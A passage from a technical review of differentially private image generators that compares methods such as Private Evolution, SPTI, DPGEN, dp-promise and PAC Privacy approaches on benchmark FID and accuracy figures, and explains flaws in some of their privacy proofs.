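| Camelyon | 111.9 | 52.8 | 45.2 | 31.0 |

Either summary alone gives most of the improvement, and the sines and cosines are slightly better. It is less clear how much the warm-up helps on Fashion-MNIST. FETA-Pro's FID was 27.8, but the paper gives the FID without any warm-up as 28.8 in one place and 53.5 in another.

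Training on the sines and cosines before the average pictures worsened the FID on Camelyon from 31.0 to 37.7. The small one-pass generator was also essential. When the researchers trained the diffusion model to match the noisy sines and cosines directly, the CIFAR-10 FID was 237.6, worse than the 206.4 for DP-SGD with no warm-up. A diffusion model makes an image in many steps, and the summary describes only finished images, so it contains little information about the steps in between.

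The extra stage added about four minutes to a 20-hour training run on CIFAR-10. Combining it with public pretraining gave mixed results, and the researchers advise against the combination.

### Fitting a generator to one noisy summary

DP-MERF, an older method, trains a generator on the sines and cosines alone and never uses DP-SGD. It starts by drawing $K/2$ lists of random numbers $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_{K/2}$, each as long as an image. It then turns each image $x$ into $K$ numbers:

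$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{K}}\,\big(\cos(\omega_1^\top x),\ \sin(\omega_1^\top x),\ \dots,\ \cos(\omega_{K/2}^\top x),\ \sin(\omega_{K/2}^\top x)\big)$$

Since $\cos^2 + \sin^2 = 1$, the squares of these numbers add up to $\frac{2}{K} \times \frac{K}{2} = 1$, so the list has length 1 for every image and doesn't need clipping. As in FETA-Pro's middle stage, DP-MERF averages these lists over the private images, adds noise once and trains a generator to match the noisy average. This took about a minute on CIFAR-10, compared with 20.5 hours for DPDM.

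The images are crude. DP-MERF's FID on MNIST was 113.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 106.3 at $\varepsilon = 10$, compared with 36.1 and 4.4 for DPDM. The noise can't be the main reason for the poor quality, because increasing $\varepsilon$ tenfold barely changed DP-MERF's FID.

### Private Evolution: voting on generated images

Lin, Gopi and colleagues introduced a method that trains no network on private images in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023). A large public generator can probably already produce pictures close to the private ones, but it rarely does so by chance. Their method, Private Evolution, uses the private images to steer it:

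1. Generate a set of random candidate images with an existing model.
2. Use a public network to turn every private image and every candidate into a list of features. Each private image then votes for the candidate with the nearest features.
3. Add privacy noise to the vote counts.
4. Draw a new set of candidates at random, in proportion to the noisy counts.
5. Generate variations of those candidates, and repeat from step 2. With a diffusion model, the developer can do this by adding some diffusion noise to a candidate and having the model remove it.

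Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays and five candidates, and plans ten rounds of voting with a total of $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. One round alone would need noise with a standard deviation of about 3.7 on each count. Ten rounds need $\sqrt{10}$ times as much, or about 12. One round might go like this:

| Candidate | Votes | Noise | Noisy count | Chance of each draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
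| A | 430 | +9 | 439 | 43.6% |
| B | 310 | −14 | 296 | 29.4% |
| C | 180 | +6 | 186 | 18.5% |
| D | 75 | −11 | 64 | 6.4% |
| E | 5 | +17 | 22 | 2.2% |

If Anna's scan voted for C, removing it would change C's count from 180 to 179 and leave the other counts unchanged. Noise of about 12 easily hides a change of 1. Replacing her scan with another could move a vote from C to B, which is a change of length $\sqrt 2$, so the replace-one version of the guarantee needs about 1.4 times as much noise.

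The noise barely affects the popular candidates, but it happened to raise E's share from 0.5% to 2.2% and could just as easily have cut it to zero. If E were the only candidate that showed a rare disease, the noisy votes could not reliably show that five patients had it.

The amount of noise doesn't depend on the number of voters, so it matters much less with a large dataset. *Synthesize Privacy-Preserving High-Resolution Images via Private Textual Intermediaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested Private Evolution on 300,000 photographs of bedrooms with 2,000 candidates, an average of 150 votes per candidate. The FID was 40.4 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and no better at $\varepsilon = 10$. The paper also tested it on 200 photographs of two cats with 200 candidates, an average of one vote per candidate. The noise did matter there, and the FID improved from 64.6 at $\varepsilon = 1$ to 51.0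 at $\varepsilon = 10$.

Private Evolution also works with commercial generators that the developer can use only over the internet. The private images never go into the generator. *How to DP-fy Your Data* points out that the developer therefore doesn't have to trust the company that runs the generator.

### Where voting works

Voting can't help if the generator never produces anything like the private images. Gong and colleagues tested Private Evolution, DP-MERF and DPDM in *DPImageBench*, and the FETA-Pro paper used the same benchmark. The table gives downstream accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ and then at $\varepsilon = 10$ for images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

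| Dataset | DP-MERF | Private Evolution | DPDM | FETA-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80.3%, 81.3% | 27.9%, 32.7% | 89.2%, 97.7% | 97.3%, 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62.2%, 62.2% | 47.9%, 57.8% | 76.4%, 85.6% | 83.4%, 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.2%, 29.0% | 64.6%, 75.3% | 28.9%, 36.8% | 37.9%, 47.0% |
| CelebA | 81.0%, 81.2% | 70.5%, 74.2% | 74.5%, 91.8% | 90.0%, 95.2% |
| Camelyon | 60.4%, 58.3% | 63.3%, 64.9% | 80.6%, 79.5% | 84.0%, 84.3% |

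Private Evolution was far ahead of the other three on CIFAR-10, whose subjects are common in public photographs. Its FID of 9.2 at $\varepsilon = 10$ was the best of any method in the benchmark, including those that fine-tune a pretrained model with DP-SGD. It was far behind on handwritten digits, and on the tissue images in Camelyon it did little better than guessing between the two classes. A hospital would therefore need a generator that already produces convincing medical images.

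When no suitable model exists, *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (Lin, Baltrusaitis and Wang, 2025) replaces the generator with a computer graphics program or a physics simulator. The voting works as before, but the method still needs a program that can draw the right kind of picture.

Voting copes best with high resolution. These are FIDs on CelebA at $\varepsilon = 10$, with downstream accuracy in brackets:

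| Method | 32×32 | 64×64 | 128×128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPDM | 28.8 (91.8%) | 106.7 (78.7%) | 210.8 (71.1%) |
| DP-FETA | 24.8 (94.2%) | 89.4 (82.6%) | 173.6 (69.3%) |
| FETA-Pro | 20.0 (95.2%) | 72.7 (90.4%) | 146.3 (73.4%) |
| Private Evolution | 22.0 (74.2%) | 26.8 (70.2%) | 59.4 (68.9%) |

Private Evolution gets its fine detail from the public model, while the other methods have to learn it through noisy gradients. Each vote in Private Evolution also counts once, regardless of how many pixels the image has. However, Private Evolution has the lowest accuracy at all three sizes, so its faces look realistic but are not very useful for training a classifier to tell men from women.

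### Voting through descriptions

Wang and colleagues' method, SPTI, searches over text instead of images. A language model writes random image descriptions, and a text-to-image model generates an image from each one. Each private image counts as a vote for the generated image nearest to it, and the developer adds noise to the vote counts. The language model then rewrites the winning descriptions to make new candidates. After ten rounds, the text-to-image model produces the final images from the surviving descriptions. The idea is that a short text is easier to search over than a large image, and that a good text-to-image model will fill in the detail.

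The table compares FIDs for Private Evolution and SPTI. The cat photographs are 512 pixels on a side and the rest are 256.

| Dataset | Images | Private Evolution, ε = 1 | SPTI, ε = 1 | Private Evolution, ε = 5 | SPTI, ε = 5 | Private Evolution, ε = 10 | SPTI, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 300,000 | 40.4 | 26.7 | 41.1 | 26.6 | 41.7 | 27.3 |
| Screenshots | 24,798 | 50.5 | 36.5 | 49.0 | 21.4 | 39.3 | 18.8 |
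| European art | 15,154 | 76.5 | 50.8 | 74.4 | 41.2 | 76.3 | 40.5 |
| Film frames | 13,077 | 197.1 | 171.9 | 181.8 | 146.2 | 195.6 | 148.3 |
| Two cats | 200 | 64.6 | 119.7 | 51.3 | 117.0 | 51.0 | 113.9 |

SPTI performs best on every dataset except the cats, probably because those photographs show two particular cats, and a description such as "a grey cat on a sofa" could fit millions of others. Medical scans might cause the same problem if a general-purpose language model cannot adequately describe the details that matter in them. Wang and colleagues identify specialised medical images as a likely weakness of the method.

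The researchers made the dataset of frames from an animated film because the public models might already have been trained on the standard benchmarks. This dataset has by far the worst FIDs, even with SPTI. The frames may be harder to imitate, but bedroom pictures in the public training data could also have contributed to the good results on bedrooms.

Voting on the drawings works much better than voting on the text. When Wang and colleagues captioned the private images and matched those captions with the candidate descriptions instead, the FID at $\varepsilon = 1$ rose from 26.7 to 40.7 on bedrooms and from 36.5 to 121.9 on screenshots. A description that sounds right doesn't always produce the right picture. But voting on drawings selects whatever text works with one image model, so the results may not transfer to another. The final screenshot descriptions gave an FID of 150.7 with DALL-E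 3, a different company's model.

Wang and colleagues' pipeline still begins by captioning every private image, although the version that votes on drawings never uses the captions. They acknowledge this and keep the step for completeness. Their experiments used GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-VL-Max for captions. A hospital should leave the step out, because sending patients' scans to an outside service would reveal them to that service, whatever the $\varepsilon$ of the final images.

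SPTI also beat private fine-tuning on CelebA-HQ portraits at 256 by 256 pixels. At $\varepsilon = 1$ its FID was 33.3, compared with 57.0 for a latent diffusion model fine-tuned with DP-SGD. The fine-tuned model was a weak baseline. Its listed settings were 280 million parameters, a batch size of 256 and a noise multiplier of 1.46, which would make the noise at each step about 95 times the clipping norm. Tsai and colleagues trained far fewer parameters and reported an FID of 20.0 at the same $\varepsilon$ and resolution. The two papers may have calculated FID differently, but private fine-tuning can clearly do much better than 57.0.

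### Why summaries do better when ε is very small

At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ on Fashion-MNIST, the two most accurate methods in *DPImageBench* were DP-Kernel (71.2%) and DP-MERF (70.6%), neither of which adds noise to gradients. DP-Kernel is similar to DP-MERF but adds noise to the generator's training loss instead of the features. Gong and colleagues conclude that methods which add noise to short lists of numbers degrade less as privacy gets stricter.

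Fashion-MNIST and MNIST both have about 5,500 training images per class in this benchmark, so one image can move a class average by at most $1/5{,}500$. With 10,000 sines and cosines per image and one release, the noise on the average has length $\sigma\sqrt{10{,}000}/5{,}500$, and the average itself can't be longer than 1. The table gives a rough comparison with the noise in one step of Dockhorn and colleagues' MNIST model, whose average gradient can't be longer than $C$.

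| ε | Noise on a class average (maximum signal 1) | Noise on one gradient step (maximum signal $C$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 26.6 $C$ |
| 1 | 0.07 | 5.9 $C$ |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.80 $C$ |

This overstates the advantage of summaries, because the noise in DP-SGD partly cancels over thousands of steps and the average of many different images usually has a norm much less than 1. The summary is still accurate enough to be useful at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, where DP-SGD can make only slow progress.

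The ranking at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ is less certain. Dockhorn and colleagues reported 72.3% for DPDM on the same dataset and at the same $\varepsilon$, slightly above both winners, using a network about half the size of the benchmark's. DP-MERF also scored higher at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ (70.6%) than at $\varepsilon = 1$ or $\varepsilon = 10$ (62.2% at both). Less noise shouldn't make a method worse, so some of these differences must be due to chance.

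DP-MERF gains little from a looser privacy guarantee. Its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST didn't change between $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 10$, while DPDM's rose by more than nine points. Once the noise on the summary is small, nearly all the remaining error comes from what the summary leaves out. Very different sets of images can have almost the same average, and a generator can match that average by repeating a few similar pictures many times. On MNIST at $\varepsilon = 10$, only 3% of real images had a DP-MERF image close by, compared with 73% for DPDM. DPDM trains with DP-SGD, which can use the larger privacy budget to learn more detail because it computes a new gradient from the images at every step.

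Voting reaches a similar limit when there are many voters. SPTI's FID on bedrooms was slightly worse at $\varepsilon = 10$ than at $\varepsilon = 1$, so the larger privacy budget didn't help. Switching to a slower version of the same public image model lowered the FID from 26.7 to 25.4 without changing $\varepsilon$.

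## Why the protection cannot simply be fitted to the images at hand

DP-SGD sets its noise level for an image that changes the model as much as clipping allows. Most real images probably change it much less, especially in a collection of similar images. Several image generators use some version of a method that measures how much the actual images differ and adds only as much noise as they seem to need, and the privacy claims for at least one of these generators are false.

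### Every possible pair of datasets

The inequality in the definition has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including ones that nobody will ever collect. A small example shows why checking only the real data isn't enough.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the average brightness of 1,000 chest X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing one scan can change the average by at most 0.001, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ the noise added to the average needs a standard deviation of about 0.0037. The hospital notices that all the scans happen to lie between 0.50 and 0.52, a range 50 times narrower than the full scale, and makes the noise 50 times smaller.

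Suppose Anna's scan replaces one of the others, and its brightness is 0.90 because she has a metal implant. If the hospital keeps the smaller noise, her scan moves the average by about five standard deviations of that noise, and anyone who knows the other 999 scans can tell that hers is included. If the hospital measures the range again, both the range and the noise become 20 times wider. The published number may then be one that the smaller noise would almost never produce, which also reveals that her scan is included.

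An amount of noise fitted to the private images is itself calculated from private data. A developer can fix the limit in advance, as clipping does, or measure the data with added noise and count that measurement towards $\varepsilon$, as the methods that privatise image summaries do. In principle, the same applies to every setting a developer chooses by looking at the private images. Gong and colleagues did not count the privacy loss from tuning in *DPImageBench*, so they limited it by keeping to each method's published settings where they could.

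If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the worst case for whole images is the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one, which is $2\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. This is about 111 for a 32×32 colour image. Two real photographs are usually much closer, but the definition still requires the protection to cover the worst case.

### DPGEN: random answers from the private images

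DPGEN, which Chen and colleagues presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2022, produced much better images than other private generators of its time. It relied on randomised response, an old technique for surveys with embarrassing questions. Each person chooses from a fixed list of $k$ answers, giving the true one with probability

$$\frac{e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon + k - 1}$$

and each of the others with probability $1/(e^\varepsilon + k - 1)$. With three answers and $\varepsilon = 1$, the true answer comes up 57.6% of the time and each false one 21.2%. Any answer can come from any person, and no answer is more than $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely from one person as from another.

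DPGEN applies this to pictures:

1. Take a private image and add diffusion noise to it.
2. Find the $k$ private images closest to the noisy one.
3. Choose one of the $k$ at random, with the probabilities above, so that the original is the likeliest choice.
4. Train a network to point from the noisy image towards the chosen one.

The mistake is in step 2, because the possible answers are private images. Dockhorn and colleagues proved that this breaks the guarantee. Their proof works for a dataset of any size, but an example with three images is enough to follow it.

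Let the dataset contain images A, B and C, where A is Anna's scan, and let $k = 3$, so that every image is on the list. The procedure gives one answer for each image. In the neighbouring dataset, another scan, Z, replaces Anna's. With DPGEN's $\varepsilon$ set to 1, consider the outcome in which all three answers match the first dataset:

| Dataset | Possible answers | Probability of the outcome A, B, C |
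|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, B or C | $0.576^3 = 19.1\%$ |
| Z, B, C | Z, B or C | 0 |

DPGEN claimed differential privacy without a $\delta$, which would require $0.191 \le e^\varepsilon \times 0$. No value of $\varepsilon$ satisfies this inequality. An attacker who sees A among the answers knows for certain that Anna's scan was in the data.

Allowing a small $\delta$ wouldn't make the claim true. Anna's scan appears among the three answers in 74% of runs, so $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.74. Making the answers more random wouldn't help either, because they would still be private images. If every answer were equally likely, her scan would appear in 70% of runs, and in 63% of runs with a dataset of 10,000 images.

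Dockhorn and colleagues point out two further errors. The privacy analysis omits the dependence of the choice of the $k$ nearest images on the private data, and it omits the noisy version of the private image that the network receives. They also checked DPGEN's public code and found that it picks its answers from the private training images.

Choosing the list of answers before looking at the data would solve the problem, but this is hard to do for images. A survey question may have three possible answers, while there are about $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images of MNIST's size. With a list that long, the true image would almost never be chosen. A short list of public images would be safe, but it wouldn't contain the private ones. Dockhorn and colleagues conclude that DPGEN would need fundamental changes.

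### dp-promise: counting diffusion noise as privacy noise

A diffusion model already adds Gaussian noise to its training images, and DP-SGD adds more to the gradients. *dp-promise* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) argues that some of this second noise is unnecessary. It splits training into two phases. In Phase I, the network learns only the noisiest steps, from some step $S$ up to 1,000, without clipping or privacy noise. In Phase II, it learns the remaining steps with DP-SGD and noise multiplicity.

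Their proof starts from the formula for a noisy image. Dividing $x_t$ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ gives the original picture plus Gaussian noise with variance $(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$. Two pictures can be at most $2\sqrt d$ apart, so the largest possible difference, measured in standard deviations of the noise, is

$$\mu = 2\sqrt{\frac{d\,\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Telling the two pictures apart is then no easier than telling a standard Gaussian from one shifted by $\mu$. For comparison, $\varepsilon = 1$ with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ corresponds to a $\mu$ of about 0.27.

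For a 32×32 colour picture, Wang and colleagues give $\bar\alpha_t = 0.0004$ at step 900, which makes $\mu$ about 2.2 for one noisy copy. At step 500, $\mu$ would be about 32, which is effectively no protection. This is why Phase I covers only the final steps. Wang and colleagues set $S$ to 900 for digits, 925 for small faces and 950 for 64×64 faces, because larger pictures need heavier noise to hide them.

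Random batches reduce the total $\mu$. On MNIST, the formula gives a $\mu$ of about 0.06 for all of Phase I. Because the squares of the $\mu$ values add up across the phases, Phase I would use well under a tenth of the budget at $\varepsilon = 1$.

The FIDs are good. All the methods below start from a model pretrained on ImageNet:

| Dataset | ε | dp-promise | DPDM, pretrained | Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' method |
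|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 21.8 | 27.6 | 26.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 17.9 | 20.9 | 19.8 |
| CelebA, 32×32 | 1 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| CelebA, 32×32 | 10 | 6.0 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| CelebA, 64×64 | 1 | 29.1 | 58.3 | n/a |
| CelebA, 64×64 | 10 | 25.3 | 46.5 | n/a |

Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the method in the last column because its code was not public. Their version scored 19.8 on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 10$, but Ghalebikesabi and colleagues had reported 9.8, so the lead over that method is doubtful.

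It is also unclear how much Phase I contributes. Wang and colleagues tested this at $\varepsilon = 10$, with $S$ lowered to 800 to give Phase I a larger role. Leaving Phase I out raised the FID only from 2.3 to 2.5 on MNIST and from 6.5 to 6.8 on Fashion-MNIST. At least on these small images, most of dp-promise's lead seems to come from its other settings.

### The dispute over dp-promise

In an appendix to *DPImageBench*, Gong and colleagues argue that dp-promise does not strictly satisfy differential privacy. The proof shows that the noisy image $x_t$ is private, then relies on post-processing to cover everything that training does with it. Post-processing requires that later steps use nothing else from the private data. But the loss compares the network's guess with the exact noise $n$, and anyone with $x_t$, $n$ and the step number can calculate the original picture:

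$$x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,n}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Privacy noise protects a record only if it stays secret. In Phase I, training uses the noise as the correct answer.

A very small network shows how an update can reveal a training image. Suppose the denoiser is a single layer that predicts the noise as $Wx_t + b$, with all its weights starting at zero, and the batch holds one image. The gradient for $b$ is $-2n$ and the gradient for $W$ is $-2\,n\,x_t^\top$. An attacker who saw this update could get $n$ from the gradient for $b$, then divide it out of the gradient for $W$ to get $x_t$. Phase I has only about 100 possible step numbers, so the attacker could try removing the noise from $x_t$ for each one. One of the results would be the exact training image, however heavy the diffusion noise was.

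In a real run, each batch mixes the gradients of about 32 images, the network is much more complicated, and the attacker sees only the final weights. Recovering a picture would be far harder, so Gong and colleagues' argument refutes the proof but doesn't establish how much a dp-promise model leaks. A different proof might still establish some $\varepsilon$, since the attacker never sees $n$ directly.

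Wang and colleagues noticed a similar problem with class labels. They left the labels out of Phase I because labels would affect the weights through gradients with no added noise, as the clean picture does.

Wang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Gong and colleagues left dp-promise out of their benchmark to discourage others from relying on it. More than a year later, *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still lists dp-promise among differentially private methods without mentioning the objection. The objection looks correct, so dp-promise's $\varepsilon$ values in the table above are unproven, and its FIDs don't show what image quality is possible at those privacy levels.

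### When diffusion noise can count

The noise in a diffusion model can protect privacy if it is added after the calculation on the private images and nothing later uses the noise separately. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (Cheng, Kim and Park, 2026) uses the noise that a random sampler adds during generation. Its denoiser is a weighted average of the private images rather than a network trained on them, and at each step it gives more weight to the images that resemble the current noisy picture.

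With each image's contribution clipped to length $C$, adding or removing one image changes the average by at most $2C/N$, where $N$ is the number of images. Because this change has a known limit, the Gaussian noise that the sampler usually adds can also serve as privacy noise.

Cheng and colleagues had to avoid fitting their method to the private images. A weighted average normally divides by the sum of the weights, but that sum depends on those images. They divide by a fixed public number instead, which makes the denoiser less accurate but needs no extra privacy accounting.

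The method has two major drawbacks. The noise shrinks as the picture becomes clearer, so the last steps leak the most, and the method has to use a denoiser trained on public images for them. Generating each new picture also uses the private images again, so the privacy loss grows with the number of pictures, unlike with a privately trained model.

Cheng and colleagues say that an equivalent guarantee for an ordinary neural denoiser remains an open problem, because nobody can calculate how much one training image could change a trained network's output.

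### PAC Privacy: assuming where the data come from

Another option is to change the definition so that it depends on the data. In 2023, Xiao and Devadas proposed PAC Privacy, named after the phrase "probably approximately correct" from learning theory. It assumes that the private dataset $X$ is drawn at random from a distribution the attacker knows. The guarantee limits how much better the attacker can reconstruct part of the data after seeing the output $M(X)$ than from the distribution alone.

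Let $p_0$ be the best chance of success beforehand and $p$ the chance afterwards. PAC Privacy relies on the inequality

$$p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0} \le I(X; M(X))$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much the output reveals about the data on average. If the attacker starts with a 1% chance, a limit of $I = 1$ allows that to rise to about 36%, and a limit of 0.5 allows 22%. For the chance to stay below 2.7%, which is roughly what differential privacy gives at $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit has to be about 0.01.

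To set the noise, a developer runs the procedure on many datasets drawn from the assumed distribution and records how much the output varies in each direction. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance in direction $i$ and the limit on the mutual information is $\beta$, the noise in that direction has variance

$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\sum_j \sqrt{\lambda_j}}{2\beta}$$

Suppose the output is two numbers with variances 9 and 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. The square roots, 3 and 1, add up to 4, so the noise variances are $3 \times 4 = 12$ and $1 \times 4 = 4$. An output of a million numbers that varied in only ten directions would need noise in only those ten. The total could be much less noise than DP-SGD adds, and the developer doesn't need to work out a worst case.

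Mutual information is an average, so limiting it can still allow a serious leak about an unusual person. Suppose a summary equals 1 if any patient in the dataset has a rare implant and 0 otherwise, and only one dataset in 1,000 includes such a patient. The variance of the summary is about 0.001. For a strict limit of $\beta = 0.01$, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of only 0.22. If Anna is in the dataset and has the implant, her record shifts the centre of the output by 4.5 standard deviations, and an attacker can be almost sure that someone with the implant is in the data. Differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$ would use noise with a standard deviation of about 3.7, which would make her presence hard to detect.

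PAC Privacy therefore offers a guarantee about the typical case rather than for each individual. Even this weaker guarantee depends on assuming the right distribution. A hospital rarely knows the distribution of its patients' scans, and estimating it from the scans means tuning the noise on private data, which was the original problem.

### P3DM: measurements without a guarantee

In *PAC Privacy Preserving Diffusion Models*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2023) introduced P3DM, the first diffusion model with a PAC Privacy analysis. They based it on DPGEN, which they accept has no valid guarantee. Like DPGEN, it draws the random answers from the private images, but it adds Gaussian noise to the chosen image and relies on that noise for privacy. They also try to hide a particular attribute, such as whether a person is smiling, by picking a value of the attribute at random during generation and using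 a classifier to steer the picture towards it.

Their training loss appears to have the same gap as dp-promise. The proof covers only the noisy image, which is the network's input, but the loss also uses the direction from the private image to the noisy one as the target. Anyone with both can recover the private image exactly.

Xu and colleagues support the method with two measurements on 64×64-pixel CelebA faces. The first is a privacy score. They match each generated face with the most similar training face and use a classifier to check whether the two differ in the protected attribute. The score is the share of pairs that differ, so higher is meant to be better. The smile version of P3DM scored 0.56 and DPGEN scored 0.40, at similar FIDs of 38.0 and 39.2.

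This score is weak evidence of whether the model copies people. If P3DM reproduced training faces exactly but randomly set whether each one smiled, about half the copies would differ from their originals and the score would be about 0.5.

The second measurement estimates how much noise each model's output would need to satisfy PAC Privacy with a mutual information limit of 1. Xu and colleagues treat needing less noise as a sign that the model leaks less. The noise settings in the table are $\varepsilon$ for DPDM, but only the randomised response parameter for P3DM and DPGEN.

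| Model | Noise length, setting 5 | Noise length, setting 10 | Noise length, no privacy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3DM, smile | 280.6 | 328.0 | 331.7 |
| P3DM, gender | 283.0 | 328.8 | 332.9 |
| DPGEN | 281.3 | 329.5 | 332.0 |
| DPDM | n/a | 335.8 | 335.8 |

The differences between models are tiny, and many are within the reported variation of one to three units between runs. DPDM's figure is identical with a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 10$ and with no privacy protection, so the measurement evidently can't detect the effect of differential privacy. It probably reflects how varied the generated pictures are, since a model that produces more varied pictures has a larger covariance whether or not it copies anyone.

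The estimate also falls short of a guarantee. Xu and colleagues chose settings for 99% confidence, but the theorem behind that figure requires enough simulated runs to estimate the covariance of 12,288 pixel values, and they don't report how many they used. They describe the noise as approximately ensuring PAC Privacy.

To protect the generated pictures, they say, a developer would add the noise to each finished picture. Noise of length 330 has a standard deviation of about 3 in every pixel value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, so this noise would hide the picture completely. The pictures with an FID of 38 clearly don't contain it.

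Miao and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the noise to a small set of trained weights instead of to pictures. Their method, from October 2026, starts from a public diffusion model:

1. Draw a random sample of the private images, with replacement, and train a small add-on to the model, such as LoRA matrices.
2. Repeat this with new samples until the total variance of the trained add-ons settles down.
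3. Use the covariance to set the noise for a chosen limit on mutual information.
4. Train the add-on once more and add the noise to it, once.

PAC Privacy is reported to give better images and higher downstream accuracy than DP-SGD with both methods set to the same limit on reconstruction. This comparison favours PAC Privacy because differential privacy limits reconstruction only indirectly. DP-SGD therefore needs extra noise to meet the target, and the comparison leaves out the worst-case protection that this noise also provides.

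Miao and colleagues also prove the guarantee for noise based on the true covariance of the trained add-on, but the method estimates that covariance from repeated samples of the private images. The noise therefore again depends on the data it is meant to protect. An estimate from 50 training runs can capture variation in at most 49 directions, while an add-on has thousands of parameters. The formula on its own would add no noise in the remaining directions, where an unusual image could leave a trace.

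### Feature differential privacy: declaring part of each image public

*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes*, the source of the blurred-image method, relaxes the definition more openly. The developer chooses in advance which part of each image is public. Two datasets count as neighbours only if they differ in one image and both versions of that image have the same public part. If everything in a car photograph except the number plate is public, neighbouring datasets differ in only one plate. The inequality still has to hold for every such pair, so the definition doesn't depend on which images the developer has.

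Training on the blurred images alone uses none of the privacy budget under this definition. To learn the detail that blurring removes, a developer can switch to ordinary DP-SGD on the sharp images or keep using the blurred images throughout. The second method splits the loss into two parts, one of which depends only on the blurred image, and adds noise only to the gradient of the other.

This method needs a separate random batch for each of its two parts. If both parts used the same batch, an attacker could learn from the noise-free gradient that Anna's image was in that batch. The attacker would then know which steps used her private details, and the privacy gain from random batches would be lost.

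The experiments used AFHQ, a set of animal faces, and three million bedroom photographs from a collection called LSUN. The diffusion model had 32.8 million parameters and no other public data. These are the FIDs:

| Training | Animal faces, ε = 8 | Bedrooms, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 25.2 | 26.5 |
| Blurred images only | 149.1 | 264.2 |
| Ordinary DP-SGD from scratch | 286.7 | badly distorted colours |
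| Blurred images, then DP-SGD | 115.5 | 42.4 |
| Blurred images, then the split loss | 101.9 | 43.2 |

The split loss looks better than plain DP-SGD on animal faces, but the researchers also discarded blurry pictures from its output, which may account for some of the difference. On bedrooms it was slightly worse. The FIDs come from only 2,000 generated pictures, and the bedroom FIDs use training images as the reference, so these scores aren't comparable with FIDs from other papers.

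The bedrooms came out much better than the animal faces at a far stricter $\varepsilon$, probably mainly because their larger dataset allowed batches of 16,384, compared with 128. From the listed settings, the noise at each step was about 5.5 times the clipping norm for bedrooms and 38 times for animal faces. The small batches also make ordinary DP-SGD perform worse on the animal faces than it needs to, so the fall from 286.7 to 101.9 probably overstates the benefit of the new definition.

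Feature differential privacy gives up any protection for the public part of an image, which can be enough to identify someone. The paper's example is the Batmobile, whose owner is obvious without the number plate. Feature differential privacy therefore puts no limit on membership inference. An attacker could learn from the model that Anna was a patient if the blurred scan was recognisably hers.

The guarantee limits how well an attacker can guess the private part. The chance of a correct guess is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times what it would be from the public part alone, plus $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ that factor is 1.65, and at $\varepsilon = 8$ it is nearly 3,000. The looser bound could still protect a number plate that an attacker would otherwise guess once in a million tries, but not a yes-or-no fact such as whether a scan shows a tumour.

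The paper argues that the weaker definition could improve privacy in practice, because developers who find ordinary differential privacy too demanding tend to choose a very loose $\varepsilon$ or rely on masking alone. That is plausible when the sensitive part is small and easy to locate, but the masking also has to work every time. If an automatic detector misses a number plate, the plate becomes part of the "public" image and the model can memorise it freely. The paper doesn't recommend its own choice of blurring for real use, and leaves what is safe to make public to be decided for each application.

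## How much image quality is lost

The most direct way to measure how much privacy reduces image quality is to train the same generator with and without privacy noise, changing nothing else. *From Easy to Hard++* includes this comparison for FETA-Pro, which first trains a diffusion model on noisy summaries of the private images, then uses DP-SGD. Accuracy is measured for a classifier trained on the generated images, except in the last column, where the classifier was trained on the real images.

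| Dataset | FID, ε = 10 | FID, no noise | Accuracy, ε = 10 | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.5 | 1.1 | 98.6% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.6 | 5.7 | 88.1% | 91.0% | 94.5% |
| CelebA, 32×32 | 20.0 | 7.0 | 95.2% | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Camelyon, 32×32 | 20.3 | 6.6 | 84.3% | 86.3% | 87.7% |

The noise lowered accuracy by 0.7, 2.9, 0.1 and 2.0 points, while the FID doubled or tripled. At $\varepsilon = 1$, accuracy fell more, by 2.0, 7.6, 5.3 and 2.3 points.

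Private training already works fairly well on all of these datasets. The comparison leaves out CIFAR-10, the hardest of the paper's five datasets, where FETA-Pro reached only 47.0% at $\varepsilon = 10$. The paper also doesn't state whether the noise-free version still clipped its gradients. If it did, the table doesn't measure any damage from clipping.

The smallest differences may be due to chance. When the researchers switched to a different privacy accountant at $\varepsilon = 10$, which should have changed the noise only slightly, Camelyon accuracy rose from 84.3% to 86.0% and the FID worsened from 20.3 to 21.9. This 1.7-point change in accuracy is nearly as large as the 2.0-point difference in the table.

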